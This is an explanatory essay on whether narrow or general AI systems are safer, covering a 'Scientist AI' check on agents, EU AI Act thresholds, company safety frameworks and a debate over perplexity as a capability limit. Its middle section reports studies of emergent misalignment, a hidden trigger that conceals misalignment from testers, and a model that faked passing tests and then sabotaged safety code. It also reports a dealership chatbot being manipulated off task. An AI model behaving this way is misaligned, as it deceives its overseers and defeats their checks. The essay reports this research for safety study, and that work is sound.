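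A narrow system must also stay narrow. If it keeps learning after release, it may pick up the skills its developers left out, and a new skill makes new plans worth considering. A system that learned to break into bank accounts would have a new reason to consider stealing money. Developers can reduce this risk by freezing the system after training, but many users want one that remembers and improves.

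### The case for specialised systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the usual objections to specialisation concern human workers and become reasons in its favour when the worker is a machine. For example, a person who tightens the same bolt all day gets bored and loses other skills, but a machine built for that job doesn't need them. In computer security, an attacker who takes over a program that can only read X-rays gains much less than one who takes over a general assistant with access to email.

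El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue for specification, which means stating what a system must do precisely enough for someone to check it. A sorting program can be specified in one sentence: the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Nobody can write an equivalent sentence for a general assistant. For systems that are hard to specify, they want "specified governance", which would at least make clear who is accountable for the results.

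Even when a narrow job is hard to specify, a system built for it is easier to test than a general one. No formula states which shadows on an X-ray are tumours, but testers can measure how often a system is wrong on a representative set of X-rays. No set of tests could represent everything people ask of a general assistant.

Microsoft AI presents specialisation as a company strategy. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a November 2025 essay by its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, proposes building AI that far exceeds people at particular problems, is usually specific to one domain, and has limited autonomy. One of the essay's examples is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians working without colleagues, books or AI averaged 20%.

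But MAI-DxO is narrow only in its role. It is a scaffold that has a language model play a panel of five doctors, and it achieved its best score with o3, OpenAI's general reasoning model. Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion for everyone, would need broad abilities to be useful. "Domain-specific" therefore describes some of the intended products better than the models inside them.

### Restricting agency instead of breadth

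Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, mention that developers could make an AI agent safer by confining its knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take, or making it unable to plan far ahead. Their main proposal, however, is to build a "Scientist AI" that knows a great deal about many subjects but has no goals and takes no actions.

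One part of the Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales, it could have high generality but very low autonomy and efficacy. Scientists could use it to choose experiments, and developers could use it to check AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. Because small risks add up, the limit would have to be stricter for an agent that acts often.

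A broad system without agency can also become part of an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to double a company's profits, take that action, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues plan to prevent goals from arising inside the system, for instance by training it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on how it affects the world. Such measures wouldn't stop a user from writing the short program.

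The two kinds of restriction mainly address different dangers. Removing agency reduces the risk that a system seeks power for itself, but someone could still ask it for help making a weapon. Removing knowledge of weapons makes that misuse harder but does not change any goals the system has, so a developer worried about both dangers would need both restrictions.

### Narrow products with broad models inside

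Most AI products sold for one purpose now run on general models, and instructions are a weak way to keep them narrow. In 2023 a Chevrolet dealership in California put an assistant based on ChatGPT on its website. Visitors soon got it to write computer code, and one persuaded it to agree to sell a new car for a dollar.

Developers can make a model itself narrower by removing material from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material about biological threats. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. But they could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a filtered model may regain the missing knowledge once it can search the internet.

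Competition also makes it harder to keep systems narrow. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to make the leading systems more capable, so a safety method that works only for limited systems risks becoming obsolete. Customers also have reason to prefer general models, which are often cheaper to adapt than specialised models are to build. Carlsmith suggests that developers could use limited systems to find safety methods that work for stronger ones, but the limited systems might not find any.

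### When narrow training has broad effects

Training a model for one task can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

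The insecure code alone didn't produce this effect. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model's other answers stayed normal. It seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant deceiving someone. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a marker. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so testers who didn't know about the marker would probably have found nothing wrong.

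Fine-tuning on other harmful material has the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. An extended study by Betley's group, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported that the more capable GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

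*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but learning to be harmful in general fits the training examples more efficiently and is more stable. To get the narrow version, the researchers had to add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the medical examples + λ × KL(new model, old model).

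Here, KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers to questions outside medicine have moved from the old model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Narrow training can therefore have narrow effects, but developers may have to act to keep them narrow.

All of these experiments used harmful examples, and models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so they are evidence of the risks of flawed training data more than of specialisation itself. But such flaws can arise by accident. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a model learned to cheat on programming tasks by making failed tests appear to pass. It then tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. The researchers had told the model about ways to cheat, but the tasks came from Anthropic's real training.

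The damage seems to be fairly easy to repair once someone notices it. OpenAI's researchers restored normal behaviour in misaligned models by training them on a few hundred good examples. When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may test only the model's medical answers, and so never find out that its behaviour has changed elsewhere.

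### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act treats a model as "general-purpose" if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This applies however the developer puts the model on the market, so selling a general model only as a customer-service assistant doesn't make it narrow in law.

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models that can do only a narrow set of tasks are an exception. For example, a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

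Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, so most companies that turn a general model into a specialist one don't take on these duties.

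The Act also has rules that depend on what a system is for. Systems that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure can count as high-risk whether they are narrow or general.

The amount of computation is an imperfect guide to how general or dangerous a system is. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that many governments' rules assumed larger pretraining runs would remain the main route to better AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. The European count of computation includes later stages of training, but not the computation a model uses to reason about each request.

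### A threshold for each dangerous skill

AI companies' safety frameworks set separate thresholds for particular dangerous abilities and mostly don't address how general a model is. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for instance, if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets "critical capability levels" area by area.

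Separate thresholds for each danger suit systems with uneven abilities. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, but it didn't treat any model as High capability in cybersecurity until GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A single threshold for overall ability would have triggered both sets of safeguards at once, either too early for cybersecurity or too late for biology.

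Separate thresholds cover only the dangers on the list, so a model could acquire a harmful skill that nobody had thought to test for. Several agents could also combine skills that are each below their own threshold.

### The dispute over one yardstick

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on guessing which skills will matter. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the measure is how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a text has N tokens and the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is

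L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured this on a sample of its own code that the models hadn't seen in training. These are some of the figures from overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with perplexity calculated assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

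| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki argues that most methods in AI draw on intelligence that pretraining has already created, so better prediction should appear before new abilities do. He admits he doesn't know what those abilities will be. He wants companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

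This is somewhat urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's 13 models that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

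Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports his examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

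OpenAI's history supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Even honest comparisons between companies are difficult, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token.

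For example, two models might both give the next word a probability of 1/4. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is ln 4, or 1.39 per token. If the other splits the word into two tokens, its loss averages 0.69 per token, although it predicts the word equally well. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but a developer could still change the model's training to get a worse score.

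Third, limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The experiment in which a model went from cheating on tests to sabotage shows how reinforcement learning could lead to misalignment.

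Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A score for overall ability has problems too. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100.

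How well any single measure works depends on how uneven models are. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a hacking score of 80, and the scores of models at the agreed limit follow a bell curve with an average of 70. With a standard deviation of 5, about 2% of the models at the limit are dangerous. With a standard deviation of 20, about 31% are. Getting back to 2% would require a limit strict enough to lower the average to 40, which would also block many models that pose no threat.

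Unevenness would matter less if every model had the same pattern of strengths, because developers could measure the pattern once and set the limit to suit the most dangerous skill. The strong general factor in benchmark scores suggests that models have a good deal in common. But reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, and it can easily check whether a hacking attempt has succeeded. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability, depending on how much each had been trained to hack.

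Loss works better as an early warning, because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Tests of particular skills could then be used to judge whether the finished model is safe to release. Pachocki's proposal allows for this, since it includes "other measurements". But Constantin notes that OpenAI's leaders haven't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that didn't.
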